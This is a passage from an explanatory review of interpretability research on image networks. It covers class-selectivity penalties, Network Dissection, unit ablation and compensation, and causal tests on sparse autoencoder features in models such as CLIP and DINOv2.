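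In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, α = −1 reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. With α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the extra term. In a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, a tenfold reduction in selectivity lowered accuracy by only about 1 percentage point. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, and the strongest setting reduced the ResNet-18's accuracy to about 25%.

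A network could avoid the penalty by shifting class selectivity from single units to combinations of units. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted combinations with the highest class selectivity. These also became less selective as the penalty grew, so the networks hadn't merely shifted the selectivity. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the highest selectivity a combination could reach hardly changed.

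Networks therefore don't need as much class selectivity as they normally learn. This is consistent with the ablations, because a network trained under the penalty may recognise bedrooms differently from Zhou and colleagues' AlexNet, which lost 15 points on bedrooms without its bed unit. The result is also little evidence about concept alignment. A unit that responds to trees in 150 classes already has low class selectivity, so the penalty might even favour such units over ones that serve a single class. Running Network Dissection on the penalised networks would test this.

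### Explaining a single prediction

If the units' labels describe their roles, they should also help to explain why a network classified a particular photograph as it did. In their longer paper on Network Dissection, Zhou and colleagues tried this with the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-152 trained on Places365 and a linear classifier for human actions. The score for an action is

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N

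where xₙ is the sum of unit n's activation map and wₙ is the classifier's weight for that unit. They ranked the units by wₙxₙ and showed the labels of the highest ones. For a photograph of fishing, these were "person", "tree", "river" and "water". Another photograph showed gardening, but the classifier chose "cutting vegetables", apparently because one of the top units had mistaken the ground for a table.

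Because the classifier is linear, setting unit n to zero lowers the score by exactly wₙxₙ, so the ranking correctly shows what each unit adds, but it may not explain the choice of class. Suppose a person unit adds 3 to both "gardening" and "fishing", while a potted-plant unit adds 4 to "gardening" and subtracts 1 from "fishing". The person unit ranks high for "gardening" but has no effect on which of the two actions scores higher. Ranking the units by the difference between their contributions to the two classes, which is 0 for the person unit and 5 for the potted-plant unit, would show this. Since this layer has 2,048 units, a complete explanation should also include how much of the total score the listed units account for.

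In earlier layers, a unit's contribution to the output depends on the layers after it. Melander and colleagues estimated these contributions in a ResNet-50 with integrated gradients, then used a sparse autoencoder to find groups of units that tend to contribute together. For the class "black widow", removing the 2% of units with the largest weights in two such groups greatly reduced accuracy on black widows and hardly affected other classes. Choosing units by contribution required removing fewer of them than choosing by activation. But they matched the groups to ImageNet classes, so the experiment doesn't show what concept each unit contributes.

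### When other units compensate

A network may use a unit even if removing it reduces accuracy only slightly. If two units detect beds and a later layer needs only one of them to recognise a bedroom, the network will still recognise bedrooms after losing either unit, but not after losing both. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, propose a related explanation for why selective units had seemed unimportant.

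Zhou and colleagues encouraged this kind of redundancy by training an AlexNet with half of its conv5 units switched off at random in every batch. Removing a single unit from this network harmed the worst-affected class much less than it did in an ordinary AlexNet. Network Dissection also found far fewer interpretable units in conv5. Both the damage and the number of interpretable units fell because the information had spread over more units. The network was 2% less accurate, but its conv4 units had become more important to particular classes.

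Researchers have studied compensation most closely in language models, where later components can partly restore an output after an earlier one is removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for these backups by removing the main components, then testing which others had become important. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) measured a similar effect in a vision model by removing whole blocks of layers, one at a time and together. It compared these removals with random changes of the same size and found that the compensation depended on what the block computed, not only on the size of the change.

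A large loss can also have more than one explanation, because later layers may respond badly to activations that never occurred in training. This risk grows with the number of units removed. A single bed unit is often at zero in ordinary photographs, but 492 of the 512 units are probably never all at zero at once. Replacing a unit's map with its map from another photograph keeps that unit within its normal range, though the combination with the other units may still be unusual.

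### Causal tests on newer networks

Recent experiments mostly intervene on features of sparse autoencoders, and the effects vary widely. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) tested a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. A single concept feature was enough to identify which of the robot's tasks involved a concept with 100% accuracy. But removing a feature chosen for its match with a concept left the success rate at 93%, while removing one chosen for its link to the robot's movements lowered the rate by 14 points. The model may have had other features for the same concept, but a perfect match didn't make this kind of feature indispensable.

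*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suppressed eight selected features in an aircraft classifier, one at a time. The score of the correct class fell by at most 0.098 on average, and the predicted class never changed. Suppressing random features had almost no effect on the score. The selected features therefore influenced the classifier's output, but only very slightly.

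Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) found in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* that only 10% to 15% of the neurons and features in CLIP's vision transformer could be used to steer its output. Suppressing suitable features still improved the model's performance on three tasks, including resisting typographic attacks, in which misleading text in a photograph changes the model's answer.

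The effect of a direction can also depend on where in the image a researcher changes it. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) removed a "chocolate" direction from the patches showing a cookie in a photograph. With DINOv2 as the vision network, the model's description changed from a girl eating a chocolate cookie to one eating a sandwich. With CLIP, changing selected patches often had no effect, and changing all of them made the model describe things that weren't in the photograph. CLIP doesn't reliably keep information about an object in the patches that show it, so a direction in CLIP can match a concept without giving precise control over it.
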